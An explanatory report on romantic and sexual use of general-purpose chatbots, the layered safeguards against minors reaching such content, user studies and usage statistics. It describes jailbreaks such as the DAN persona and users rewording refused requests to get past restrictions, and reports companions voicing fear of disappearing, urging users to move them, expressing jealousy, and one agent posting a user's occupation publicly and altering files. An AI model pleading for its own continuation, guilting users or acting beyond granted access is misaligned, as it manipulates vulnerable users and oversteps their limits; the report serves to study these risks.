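# How people turn general-purpose chatbots into romantic and sexual companions, and the risks to minors

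## General-purpose chatbots, companions and safeguards: the basics

A general-purpose chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages and is sold for many tasks, from homework to writing software. Well-known examples are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google and Grok from SpaceXSI. Some people treat a chatbot as a friend, partner or lover, and one used this way over time is called a companion. In erotic roleplay, the user and chatbot act out a sexual scene in text or voice. Adults do this by choice, and researchers disagree about whether it does them good. Minors (people under 18) use the same products, and providers have had mixed success in keeping romantic and sexual exchanges away from them.

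Companion platforms, such as Replika and Character.AI, are services built for relationships or characters. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots, cites a figure of more than ten million registered Replika users by 2023. About 40% of them described their chatbot as a romantic partner or spouse. Character.AI, where users write the characters, drew over 20 million visits a month in late 2024.

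Until recently, most research on love between people and chatbots dealt with platforms like these. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people now turn to general-purpose chatbots instead. Part of its evidence comes from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with over 75,000 members, where most companions run on ChatGPT. OpenAI did not build ChatGPT for romantic companionship, and its rules and updates serve many other aims.

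Providers have also blurred the line between the two kinds of product. When Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, assessed Grok in January 2026, it found companions for erotic roleplay inside a chatbot that also searches the web and generates images. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, relayed a report that sexual uses make up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. That category is wider than companionship, so the figure doesn't show how many people treat Grok as a partner, but it makes it hard to describe Grok as a work tool that a few users have repurposed.

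### How a chatbot keeps a persona

A persona is the name, character and manner of speaking that a chatbot is set up to keep. General-purpose chatbots and companion chatbots produce personas in much the same way. Both run on a language model, a program that generates text to follow the text it receives. The model generates each reply afresh from input that includes much more than the user's last message.

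According to OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public rulebook for its models, a model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its source: OpenAI, the developer of an application, the user, a software tool, or the model itself. Users typically see only part of this list.

Four parts of the input matter most for a persona. In an invented example, Marta is learning to bake and wants to talk about it with a patient friend, whom she names Alder.

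| What the model receives | In Marta's case | What happens if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's instructions | Rules on safety and tone that Marta never sees | Alder may turn cooler or warmer overnight, though Marta has touched nothing |
| Custom instructions: standing text from the user | Alder is a patient friend who never hurries her | The name and the manner go; the facts about her baking stay |
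| Memory: stored facts about the user and past conversations | Her rye loaf collapsed in March; her sister visits on Sundays | Alder is as patient as before, but asks what she likes to bake |
| The recent conversation | Tonight's messages about a new oven | Alder loses the thread of the evening |

If Marta types that it has happened again, the model can reply in the unhurried voice of Alder, her companion character, and ask whether her rye loaf sank in the middle, as it did in March. It can do this because the product adds a few lines of stored text about their shared history to the model's input, but to Marta it looks like a friend remembering. Pang and colleagues describe this simulated memory as perhaps the most critical feature of companion systems because it gives users the continuity on which they build long commitments, including virtual marriages.

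When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the product shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI notes that users may not know this has happened or which parts the model can still use. A companion can therefore lose an old joke or a promise without any warning to the user.

The provider can also replace the model. Even if Marta's instructions and stored facts stayed the same, a new model would turn them into a somewhat different Alder. Lee and colleagues designed their study after watching the backlash in companion communities when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Companion platforms have the same problem. Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023. Pang and colleagues recount that users described grief like that of losing a human partner, and that moderators of Replika's Reddit forum pinned suicide hotlines. The company later restored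 the feature for existing users.

None of this requires breaking a rule. OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority, and the model is meant to follow the higher-level one when two conflict. Defaults for tone and style have the lowest level, so even a hint from the user can change them. Asking the chatbot to talk like a realistic pirate, for instance, lifts the default against swearing. Users can likewise ask it to be a patient friend called Alder, and adults can ask for a good deal of affectionate talk, but sexual content comes under stricter rules.

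### The layers of safeguards

A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits a kind of output. Providers use several at once, since each one misses things.

Training comes first. The provider adjusts the model so that it tends to refuse certain requests, or to answer them in a milder form. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company separates hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from defaults, which they can. It also concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document, for four reasons:

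- Training may lag behind the latest version of the rules.
- Training can teach the wrong behaviour by accident.
- Real use throws up situations that no training process covers.
- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently somewhere new.

The third and fourth reasons matter a great deal for companions. A chatbot's good behaviour on a short test question is weak evidence of how it will behave in a relationship that has lasted several months and developed its own names and habits.

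Filters are software, separate from the model, that checks what the user sends, what the model generates, or both, and can block either. OpenAI mentions blocking specific requests and monitoring accounts for unusual activity. The strictest checks are for sexual material involving children, which companies try to detect, block and report. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new tool for detecting such material, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

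The limits on an account depend on the user's age. The model receives text, and a question about algebra doesn't prove that the person asking is 15, so the product has to determine age from a stated birth date, an identity check, or age prediction, software that estimates from an account's behaviour whether its user is a minor. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) set out principles for users aged 13 to 17, and in August 2026 the company introduced a separate teen mode, a stricter set of rules and features for young users.

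According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places people in the teen mode if its system estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17. Besides limits on sexual content, the mode's rules say that ChatGPT should not engage in romantic roleplay or use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Under these rules, a chatbot persona could still patiently help a 15-year-old bake bread, but could not tell her that it had missed her.

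Parental controls are the last layer of safeguards. Parents who have linked their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is off limits, manage some settings, and receive notices, but only in certain high-risk situations. OpenAI limits what those notices reveal. The controls do not cover teenagers whose parents have never linked an account, or teenagers using a second account their parents don't know about.

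The layers of safeguards depend on one another, and identifying the user's age matters most. If the product mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, the model can follow its rules perfectly and still apply the adult ones to a child.

### What OpenAI and SpaceXSI allow adults

How much a mistake about age matters depends on what adults may have. The makers of ChatGPT and Grok have made very different choices.

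OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 bars erotica and depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual acts in text, audio and images, with exceptions for scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar contexts. It allows non-graphic romance. In one of its examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the approved reply keeps the tension but leaves out the explicit detail. A separate rule prohibits sexual material involving children without exception.

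OpenAI has gone back and forth on whether to loosen the rule. Users had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since the first Model Spec in May 2024, and in October 2025 the company announced that ChatGPT would begin to support mature content for adults who verified their age. It retreated in March 2026. Jessica Ji, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) that public pressure over child safety and mental health had grown continuously since the announcement. Lee and colleagues describe the adult mode as abandoned, but Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), from September, describes it as still under study, with no launch date. ChatGPT still applied the old limits to erotic requests that month.

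Only OpenAI can switch off the rule against erotica, and it could do so for selected accounts by changing the instructions it sends to the model. An adult mode would therefore require little change to the model itself. Identifying which users are adults is harder, and the company had made reliable age checks a condition of the plan.

Grok offers adults companions for erotic roleplay as a product feature, so an adult who wants a sexual exchange has no safeguard to get past. Common Sense Media found in January 2026 that Grok's website did not check users' ages. The mobile app asked for an age at sign-up but did not verify it, and Grok did not use other signals, such as what a user says in conversation, to judge age. Such details go out of date quickly. For example, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the contract that Grok's users accept, changed on October 12, 2026, a month after the previous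 version.

### Four ways a minor can meet romantic or sexual content

A child can end up in a sexual exchange with a chatbot in at least four different ways, and these call for different remedies. Reports of such exchanges often treat every case as a failed filter.

The plainest failure is when there is good reason to treat the user as a minor, the user makes an ordinary request, and the chatbot still produces what its provider has promised to withhold. The gaps in training make some failures of this kind likely, and testing can show how many there are. In October 2026, seven weeks after the launch of ChatGPT's teen mode, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media had tested the mode and found that its protections did not work as promised. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* similarly lists harmful and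 dangerous output from Grok even with its "Kids Mode" switched on.

In other cases, the chatbot treats the child as an adult. The child may have typed a false birth date, borrowed a parent's login, or never been asked their age, or age prediction may have misclassified them. Under the rules above, ChatGPT should then allow romance but not explicit sex. Common Sense Media found that Grok gave such users the full adult product, including erotic companions.

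A user can also bypass the safeguard on purpose with a jailbreak, an input meant to make a chatbot break its provider's rules. Adults do this too, sometimes in public. Pang and colleagues trace much of the Chinese interest in romance with chatbots to a woman who documented her relationship with a jailbroken ChatGPT persona in early 2024, in posts that got more than ten million views. Entering a false birth date is also deliberate, but it belongs with the adult-age accounts because it defeats the age check and leaves the chatbot's rules intact. Better age checks would help with false birth dates but would do little about a jailbreak that works on accounts of any age.

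Finally, the user can move to a less restricted service. This may be a companion platform, another general-purpose chatbot with looser rules, or free software that runs a model on the user's own computer, where no company controls the output. Pang and colleagues describe communities around such software with more than 50,000 members, who adjust models for romantic interaction. Moving is fairly easy because so much of a persona is text, and Lee and colleagues found adults who had moved their companions to other providers after an update spoiled them. The original service has no control over what happens after a user leaves. Its own figures may even improve when a teenager gives up and goes elsewhere, because its records can make the departure look like a successful safeguard.

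## How people build and keep a companion: interviews and forum studies

A user who moves a companion to another provider has often spent months settling on a character, saving the shared history and repairing the persona after updates. Company records can show how often people talk to a companion, but little about how they built it or what it means to them. Most of what researchers know about these questions comes from forums and interviews.

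### Who took part in the studies

Lee and colleagues ran the widest study, which combined posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a survey, and interviews of 60 to 80 minutes. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (*My Boyfriend is AI*, 2025) analysed the highest-ranked posts on the same forum when it had about 27,000 members. Pang and colleagues interviewed users of rednote, a Chinese social platform where posts about love with chatbots are popular. Feng, Xiao and Shen (*A Life of Its Own*, 2026) talked to women who had built or modified their own companions. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (*I wanted it to feel more personal*, 2026) asked more broadly why people customise chatbots, whether for work or for company.

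| Study | Material | Who took part | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 41,867 posts and comments, 43 survey answers, 13 interviews | Mostly women: 79% of survey respondents and 11 interviewees | Companion communities on Reddit, Discord and TikTok |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | 1,506 posts | Unknown, because Reddit users go by pseudonyms | The forum's own ranking of posts |
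| Pang and colleagues | 30 interviews in Chinese | Mostly women aged 18 to 34; 13 used ChatGPT | Posts and messages on rednote |
| Feng and colleagues | 10 interviews, and the code of 12 open-source projects | Women aged 19 to 37 | Public posts on one social media platform |
| Skjuve and colleagues | 169 written questionnaires | 60% men, all in the US or UK | Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys |

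Good survey data on companions is hard to get. Lee and colleagues received 502 responses, of which 80 passed their spam check. Many of the spam responses gave the name of a product, such as ChatGPT or Grok, as the companion's name. The researchers paid the 80 people who passed, then excluded 37 whose answers looked implausible or careless, leaving 43.

These studies can show how people make companions and what the experience is like for them, but not how common the practice is or whether the average user ends up better or worse off. The researchers sought out people who were already doing it, so the studies would rarely include someone who tried a chatbot partner briefly and lost interest.

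The posts on the Reddit forum are also a selective sample. The forum welcomes favourable stories and bans debate about whether chatbots are conscious, and its top-ranked posts are the ones members liked most. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used a language model to sort the posts, and a second model agreed only moderately with its classifications. Their figures are also easy to misread. For example, they report that 72.1% of users were single, but that category includes posts that didn't mention a partner.

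No participant in these studies gave an age under 18, and the Reddit forum bars minors. The studies therefore don't show whether a 15-year-old would build a companion in the same way.

### How the relationship starts

None of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed set out to find a romantic partner. Three started with practical matters such as job applications, and four with creative writing or roleplay. Some remembered the early exchanges as neutral and assistant-like. Several could name the moment the relationship changed, when the chatbot suddenly called them "wife" or "husband" or described itself as their boyfriend.

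Users often steer a chatbot toward affection without noticing. Pataranutaporn and colleagues quote a forum member who opened a ChatGPT account out of curiosity, then began adding emoji, saying please and thank you, and using terms of endearment, and finally named the chatbot Edgar Bloom. Each of these changes became part of the model's input and made an affectionate reply more likely.

Among the survey's 43 respondents, 23% had wanted a relationship from the start, so romance was often a surprise, but 47% had wanted emotional support. Respondents could choose several answers, and the most common was entertainment, at 65%.

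On the forum, 10.2% of the posts described a relationship that began by accident and 6.5% one that the user had sought. The rest didn't include an origin story, so about six in ten of the posts that did described an accidental start. I would be cautious even about that share. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that new members repeatedly stress that they weren't looking for love, and often add that they have friends, a family and a job. Saying so helps newcomers counter the stereotype of the lonely user, and we can't tell from a post how much they have changed the story to make it neater.

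In China, many people set out from the start to make a chatbot companion. Of the 30 people interviewed in the study by Pang and colleagues, 21 mentioned Lisa, a rednote creator with a jailbroken ChatGPT persona called DAN, named after an existing online jailbreak, "Do Anything Now". Her posts gave other users a model to copy, and a community formed around hashtags such as "AI boyfriend", where people compared persona settings and marked anniversaries. Five interviewees also mentioned recommendations from friends.

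The best-known early case in English appeared in January 2025, when The New York Times profiled a 28-year-old married woman under the name Ayrin. She had used ChatGPT's personalisation settings to create a boyfriend called Leo, and averaged more than 20 hours a week talking to him. When a conversation reached its maximum length, she had to start a new one and teach the chatbot many of the details again. She grieved each time. Ayrin had a husband and friends, and she set up Leo on purpose, so she does not fit the image of an isolated user or of someone who fell into a romance by accident.

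### Discovering a character or writing one

Once a relationship is under way, users differ on how much of the companion's character they should decide. Some write the traits they want into custom instructions. Others would rather find out who the companion "is" by talking to it, and feel that choosing its traits would spoil the discovery.

Lee and colleagues asked their survey respondents how often they used various ways of steering a companion and how they felt about doing so. A clustering algorithm sorted the answers into three types of user:

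- **High openness to steering.** These users ask directly for the behaviour they want. One interviewee, a former family therapist, asked for humour and reflection.
- **Mixed openness.** They prefer indirect methods, and readily take the companion to another model when new restrictions change it.
- **Low openness.** They steer very little. One woman encouraged her companion to define his own identity and hesitated to control how he behaved.

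Overall, the respondents leaned towards leaving the companion alone. The types are only a rough guide because there were only 43 answers, and the researchers warn that people move between types.

Even users who never write instructions strongly influence their companion's personality. Several interviewees noticed that their companions mirrored their own interests and manner, and one thought hers flirted because she did. Users therefore supply much of the personality they feel they are discovering. Some people combine the two approaches by letting a personality develop in conversation and then writing it into custom instructions, sometimes using text the chatbot drafted.

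In the Chinese interviews, 19 of the 30 people had thought about their own emotional needs when they set up the persona. One woman gave her chatbot the character of a violent former boyfriend, whom she still missed. Another modelled hers on a man who had turned her down, and wrote in the instructions that he did not like her. When she asked the chatbot whether she could be its girlfriend, it said no, and she felt rejected again.

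Some users become uncomfortable controlling their companion as they grow more attached to it. One interviewee at first compared herself to a film director, rewriting or regenerating any reply that didn't suit the story. But six of the 30 interviewees eventually deleted all their instructions because they wanted an independent partner. One said that giving the companion a prompt had come to feel like bullying. Deleting the instructions leaves the model, its training and any stored memory in place, so the persona does not become free in the way these users hoped, but they no longer see themselves as its author.

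One woman interviewed by Feng and colleagues went further and negotiated the instructions with her companion, which ran on Claude. After it generated a reply calling them too controlling, like an instruction manual, she deleted much of the text at what she called his strong suggestion.

Most customisation is unrelated to romance. In the survey by Skjuve and colleagues, 83% of participants wanted more useful practical help, such as clearer answers with less repetition, and 40% wanted emotional support or companionship. The survey also found that 19% wanted the chatbot to push back more, and a few wanted it to be colder and less like a friend. About 70% changed their settings again after the first attempt. In all, 41% asked the chatbot for help with the changes, usually for technical advice on improving the wording. A smaller group consulted it as they would a partner. One participant asked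 it whether it wanted a name, reasoning that a best friend's opinion should count.

In that survey, 40% had wanted emotional support or companionship, but only 8% described easier emotional support as a result, while 79% reported better practical support. The questions were open-ended, so people may have left things out, but many may have wanted companionship and mainly got practical help. The findings also mean that a provider can't identify companion users by checking who has filled in custom instructions, because most people who fill them in are trying to get work done.

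### Names, rings, pictures and voices

Users usually begin to see a chatbot as a distinct individual when it gets a name. Many respondents told Lee and colleagues that their companions had picked their own names, and some said the name changed several times before one stuck. Users value a name they didn't choose because it looks like evidence of another mind. For the same reason, they remembered being "called out" or contradicted as milestones, and found a companion that always agreed less convincing.

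After that, much of the relationship consists of small habits. One woman in the Chinese study opened the app only late at night, alone in her bedroom with the lights off, so that the outside world couldn't interfere. Another participant sent his companion pictures of lunch and asked what it was having. A third said her companion had become real to her through repeated "good mornings" and "good nights" rather than any single event.

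Users on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI also mark the relationship with rings, weddings held in roleplay, and mugs and pillowcases with the companion's portrait. After a companion named Kasper "proposed", one poster found several rings online, sent the chatbot photos and bought the one it picked. Pictures of the couple were the most common theme in the 2025 posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed, making up about 20%. Users often grow fond of the mistakes that image generators make, such as the two left arms and misspelled "happy" in one anniversary picture.

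Some people care more than others about a companion's voice. One Chinese interviewee kept abandoning companions because of their voices, finding the English one too "greasy" and the Chinese one foreign-sounding. Forum members defended ChatGPT's older voice mode when they feared losing it, and one complained that with the new voice, the companion seemed not to know what their relationship was.

Users work to keep their companions believable. Nearly everyone in these studies knows that they are talking to software, and many say so freely. Pang and colleagues compare their attitude to that of game players, who agree to take the rules seriously while they play. When the software fails, users explain the failure as part of the story. One interviewee said that a companion with a faulty memory was "having a bad day". Another invented a car crash and amnesia to avoid admitting that the model could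 no longer process their earlier conversation.

### Memory documents

Such stories can explain a small lapse. For larger ones, users keep their own records, because a product's built-in memory is limited and the provider controls it.

A memory document describes the companion, the user and their history, and the user can give it to the chatbot at the start of a new conversation. The people Lee and colleagues interviewed kept extensive collections of these documents, on the chatbot platform and in outside programs such as Google Docs. The documents record milestones, past discussions and what the companion has said about itself. One woman saved a passage in which her companion had explained who he was, in case she ever needed to remind him.

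Users regularly prune their memory files because the files grow too long and outdated facts lead to wrong replies. In the invented case of Marta and Alder, Marta might keep the collapsed rye loaf and drop the twenty conversations about flour prices. She would then be deciding what Alder "remembers", a power over the relationship that no one has with a human friend.

The chatbot often helps write the file, and in some cases it proposed the idea. Some companions also produced statements about being afraid of disappearing. Users took these as signs of an instinct for self-preservation, and Lee and colleagues found that they often strengthened the bond. A language model can generate such a plea because it fits the story of two lovers under threat, whether or not the model feels any fear. Either way, the user puts more work into the relationship and becomes more reluctant to leave it.

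Other simulated needs have a similar effect on users. Companions in the Chinese study expressed jealousy and insecurity. One went quiet whenever the user mentioned going out with close female friends, then said it hoped he wouldn't forget about it, and he felt guilty. Another asked a woman how long it would be before she replaced it with a more advanced AI. These users had partly wanted a relationship without demands, but they ended up having to reassure their companions.

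### What users say they gain

The 13 interviewees in the study by Lee and colleagues mostly spoke warmly of their companions. Six said their companion met emotional needs that the people around them did not, and five valued having a place free of judgment. Three mentioned personal development, three mentioned help managing emotions, and three mentioned working through trauma. Two said they were less lonely. Five had human partners, and only one of them had kept the companion secret from a spouse.

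About half described past trauma, including bereavement and complex post-traumatic stress disorder, a condition that can follow prolonged abuse. Eight of the 13 said, without being asked, that they were autistic or had ADHD, and many saw this as a key reason the relationship suited them. A forum member with borderline personality disorder, cited by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, described a possible reason for this. She said she scanned people's every word and glance for signs of dislike, but didn't do this with the chatbot.

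Eight out of 13 can't be treated as a rate, because neurodivergent people may be more likely to form these relationships, to join forums about them, or to volunteer for an interview about them, and this study can't separate the three. The study does give a reason to take care with sudden changes to a companion, since some of the people affected use it to cope with an illness or a loss.

Pang and colleagues propose an "AI Amplifier Effect" to explain why the same technology seems to help one person and harm another. They argue that the chatbot follows the user's lead and so strengthens the user's existing emotional direction. The woman who had recreated her violent former boyfriend slowly reshaped the persona into a supportive one, and said she had become calmer and more confident at work. Another woman, who enjoyed making her companion apologise, said she had become more selfish and quicker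 to take offence. Her therapist had first suggested talking to a chatbot but later advised her not to rely on it too much.

The theory is plausible and fits the way these models work, but the researchers did not measure anyone's state of mind before the relationship began. Without that measurement, they can explain any improvement afterward by saying the user was already growing, and any decline by saying she was already withdrawing. Testing the theory requires a study that starts before the outcome, which interviews can't provide.

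### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

Users can save a persona's instructions and history, but the model belongs to the company. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind many companions, with little warning. GPT-4o was known for humour and spontaneity, and also for agreeing too much. OpenAI had described an earlier version as overly flattering.

Posts from the following weeks read like accounts of a death or a breakup. One user wrote that the companions were nothing like themselves on GPT-5. Another, "happily married" to a chatbot for ten months, couldn't stop crying after it rejected an expression of love for the first time. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o, which brought relief, but only for paying customers. One poster had applied for a 13-hour work shift to afford getting her companion back.

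Lee and colleagues tried to measure how the mood changed across the forum. They scored the words in each day's posts for pleasantness and for the sense of being in control, then compared the trends before and after the release. Both scores had been rising slightly and then began to fall, but the change was modest. On a scale from 0 to 1, pleasantness had been rising by 0.00017 a day and afterwards fell by 0.00033 a day, or about 0.03 over a hundred days. There was little immediate drop. The topics shifted more clearly, with members sharing fewer pictures and creative prompts and spending more time discussing what the company had done.

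The method also can't show that GPT-5 alone caused the decline, because in September 2025 OpenAI also began sending some sensitive conversations to a more cautious model. In the forum data, threads about this rerouting contained the most negative language of any topic, followed by threads about refusals. Threads about how a new model had changed a companion's replies were only mildly negative. Users seem to have tolerated these changes more easily than being rerouted or refused.

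Some people preferred GPT-5. One survey respondent called it less overblown, and another was glad that her companion no longer agreed with everything mindlessly.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, though given ChatGPT's size, that could be several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, with petitions and farewell posts. This time they had two weeks' notice, and many had already learned to keep copies of everything.

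### Restrictions, workarounds and the ethics of jailbreaks

People in these relationships tend to see a refusal as something the company does to the companion. They told Lee and colleagues that OpenAI had "silenced", "censored" or "lobotomized" their partners. A message meant to protect the user can instead lead them to side with the companion against the company.

Users respond to the chatbot's restrictions in different ways. Some reword requests that they expect it to refuse, and some share workarounds in forums or private groups. Others won't use jailbreaks. A woman over 65 said she wouldn't use one on her companion because it would be like trying to hack him. She did try gentler ways of keeping the conversation she wanted, so she objected to forcing him, not to every way of avoiding a restriction. In the DAN trend of 2024, by contrast, users created the boyfriend with a jailbreak.

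Lee and colleagues conclude that obstacles rarely end these relationships, and question whether restricting companionship is the best way to protect people. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that some users are very persistent and that abrupt, cold replies can distress them. It can't show how many people a restriction deters, because those who gave up after a refusal would have had little reason to join a companion forum or answer a survey about companions. Adults defending a relationship of many months are also a poor guide to how a refusal affects a curious teenager on the first evening.

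### Moving a companion to another provider

When repairs fail, users can copy the custom instructions and memory documents to a new service and see whether the persona reappears there. The people Lee and colleagues interviewed had moved companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini and Le Chat (from the French company Mistral), and in one case to a model on the user's own computer.

A companion moved to another chatbot is usually recognisable but different. One woman said her companion on Grok still said all the same things, maybe a little less poetically. Users described Claude as kind and understanding but less spontaneous than GPT-4o. Many disliked Grok's "frat-boy" manner but praised Grok for having fewer restrictions. A man who had moved his companion to Gemini accepted that the companion would be a little different.

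Whether the companion survives such a move depends on what the user thinks it is. Someone who sees it as a set of memories and traits can move it to any capable model, but someone who fell in love with the way GPT-4o wrote may not be able to transfer what they loved. Survey respondents disagreed sharply on this question, and most preferred to stay with one provider and change models within it. Several said that their companion had expressed panic or fear and encouraged the move, which made the transfer feel like a rescue.

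Five of the ten women in the study by Feng and colleagues kept the persona and its records separate from any one model, so that they could run the same companion on ChatGPT one day and Claude the next. An update by a single company then does much less damage. But each company also sees only part of the relationship, so it is less likely to notice if the relationship becomes harmful.

### Companions that act between conversations

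An ordinary chatbot does nothing until the user writes, but seven of these ten women had set a timer that starts the model at intervals, and nine had companions that could message first. Nine had also connected tools that let the model do things outside the conversation, such as edit files or order food. Six had no programming experience when they began.

Suppose Marta set up Alder in this way. At three in the afternoon, a timer would send the model her memory document, the time of her last message and a choice of activities. The model might write a note about the quiet day, look up a recipe, or message her to ask how the new oven was. If the program saved the note, the model, as Alder, could tell her that evening that he had spent the afternoon thinking about bread.

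Users can know that a timer starts their companion and still be moved by what it does. One woman had mentioned in passing a school she regretted not attending. Later, after the timer started her companion, it searched the school's website, and she was deeply moved. When the interviewers asked whether the timer made a difference, she replied that waking him up was programmed, but what he did next was his own decision. Feng and colleagues repeatedly found that people credit the companion with a will of its own at the point where the model, rather than a fixed instruction, determines what happens next.

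That belief shapes what they build next. The same woman went to great trouble to connect an email account so that her companion could write to pen pals, partly to give him some privacy from her. He used it only a few times, but she did not regret the effort. Another woman kept a file of wishes her companion expressed, including those the companion could never fulfil.

Feng and colleagues also read the code of 12 open-source projects to compare companionship programs with assistance programs. Both kinds use memory and timers, but for different purposes. GAIA, an assistant, records what the user has said and excludes the model's own claims. Miru, a companion, also stores the model's impressions of the user, which the user never confirmed and which may be wrong. Miru's instructions describe a long absence as a possible sign of coldness and an unanswered message as a reason to send a light greeting.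 In another companion program, the model has to output a specific marker to stay silent, and almost anything else it generates goes straight to the user's phone. The researchers inspected the programs without running them, so they could not measure how often users receive unwanted messages.

A user's "no" can therefore have different effects depending on the program. When a user declines a game, one program waits longer before the next invitation. Miru adds the user's reaction to its record of the relationship, where it may influence later behaviour. A user could not tell from the conversation alone which of these had happened.

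The women in the study set their own limits, mostly informal ones, whereas the provider of a service such as ChatGPT makes many of these decisions for its users. One woman required confirmation before her companion spent money. Firm limits tended to come after something had gone wrong. Another woman let her companion write without restrictions until it revealed her occupation in a public forum post, which she had it delete. A third gave her companion access to her computer, then made that access read-only after it changed files and broke its own messaging connection.

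## How common it is: chat logs and public posts

Chat logs are better than interviews for estimating how common chatbot companions are, because they record what users typed rather than what users later told a researcher. The companies hold the biggest logs and publish summaries but not the conversations, so outside researchers rely on a public collection called WildChat and on whatever users post online. Estimates of romantic and sexual use range from under one conversation in a thousand to about one in ten, depending on the source.

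### What OpenAI and Anthropic counted

The best-known figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), in which a team from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard sorted a large sample of ChatGPT messages by topic. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers only conversations that people began out of an emotional or psychological need. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of emotional reliance, an attachment to the chatbot that harms their relationships or well-being or interferes with their duties.

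| Source | Material | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | One message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, May 2024 to June 2025 | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of messages |
| | | Games and role play | 0.4% of messages |
| Anthropic | About 4.5 million Claude conversations, April 2025 | All emotional conversations, including advice and coaching | 2.9% of conversations |
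| | | Companionship and roleplay | Under 0.5% of conversations |
| | | Romantic or sexual roleplay | Under 0.1% of conversations |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT use, 2025 | Potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% of weekly users, 0.03% of messages |

Chatterji and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders, which put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI. They think the ranking is wrong because Zao-Sanders gathered examples by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles. That seems right, since people are much more likely to post about falling for a chatbot than about using one for a routine task like converting ounces to grams.

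None of the figures in the table measures companion use alone. A copy of the ChatGPT classifier's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of software projects, describes the 1.9% category as personal reflection and requests for advice on relationships and feelings, which would include a man asking how to apologise to his wife. The 0.4% category covers interactive games and simulations as well as roleplay, so it includes text adventures about dragons along with conversations with a chatbot husband.

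The classifier was a language model, a small version of GPT-5. Another program first removed personal details from the messages. The classifier then read each message along with up to ten earlier ones and assigned it to one of 24 categories. No one on the team saw the messages. Fiction has its own category under "Writing", and none of the 24 is for sexual content, so an erotic story would probably count as writing.

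The classifier can miss ordinary talk with a companion in the same way. When Marta tells Alder that her rye loaf has sunk again, the message looks like a question about cooking. Her custom instructions and stored memory make Alder a friend, but according to the paper, the classifier used only the messages.

The sampling may also undercount roleplay. The researchers took one message from each conversation, so a 300-message roleplay was as likely to enter the sample as a two-message question about bus times. They weighted their results by the number of messages sent each day, but that doesn't correct for conversation length. If roleplay conversations run longer than most, the 0.4% figure understates roleplay's share of all messages.

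Chatterji and colleagues also left out several groups:

- users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages
- users who gave an age under 18
- people who used ChatGPT without logging in
- deleted conversations
- accounts that someone had deactivated or OpenAI had banned.

People who have intimate chats are probably more likely than most to opt out or delete their data, and those who kept asking for forbidden material are more likely to have lost their accounts. These exclusions probably lower the figures, though the published data can't show by how much. The study also can't measure use by minors. A 16-year-old who gave a false birth date would be counted as an adult.

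Anthropic's method removes even more sexual content. Before counting emotional conversations, its researchers excluded requests for stories, fictional dialogues and other writing, because they considered Claude a tool in those rather than a conversation partner. They also excluded roleplay with fewer than four user messages. These exclusions make sense for a study of companionship, but they leave erotic fiction and short sexual exchanges out of the results.

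The remaining romantic and sexual roleplay came to fewer than about 4,500 conversations, too few for Anthropic to analyse further. The company says one cluster in this group, about managing a romantic relationship, might fit better under advice than roleplay.

Anthropic bans sexually explicit content and trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, and it attributes the low figure of 0.1% partly to that training. The figure is therefore a poor measure of demand, since people who want an erotic companion have good reason to use other products. On Grok, for instance, sexual uses reportedly make up well over half the traffic. The two figures measure different things, but a gap that large suggests that a product's rules strongly influence how people use it.

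In the Claude logs, longer counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, although the person had not come for that. This supports the stories people tell in interviews. Anthropic did not follow individual users over time, so it couldn't see whether they later came back for companionship.

### What has changed since 2025

Personal use of ChatGPT has grown. OpenAI data released in February 2026, drawn from 100,000 conversations on consumer accounts, show that the share of messages about work fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025 (Axios, *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads*, 2026). During the period covered by the 2025 paper, the share of messages in which people expressed a view or a feeling without asking for anything rose from just under 8% to 13.8%.

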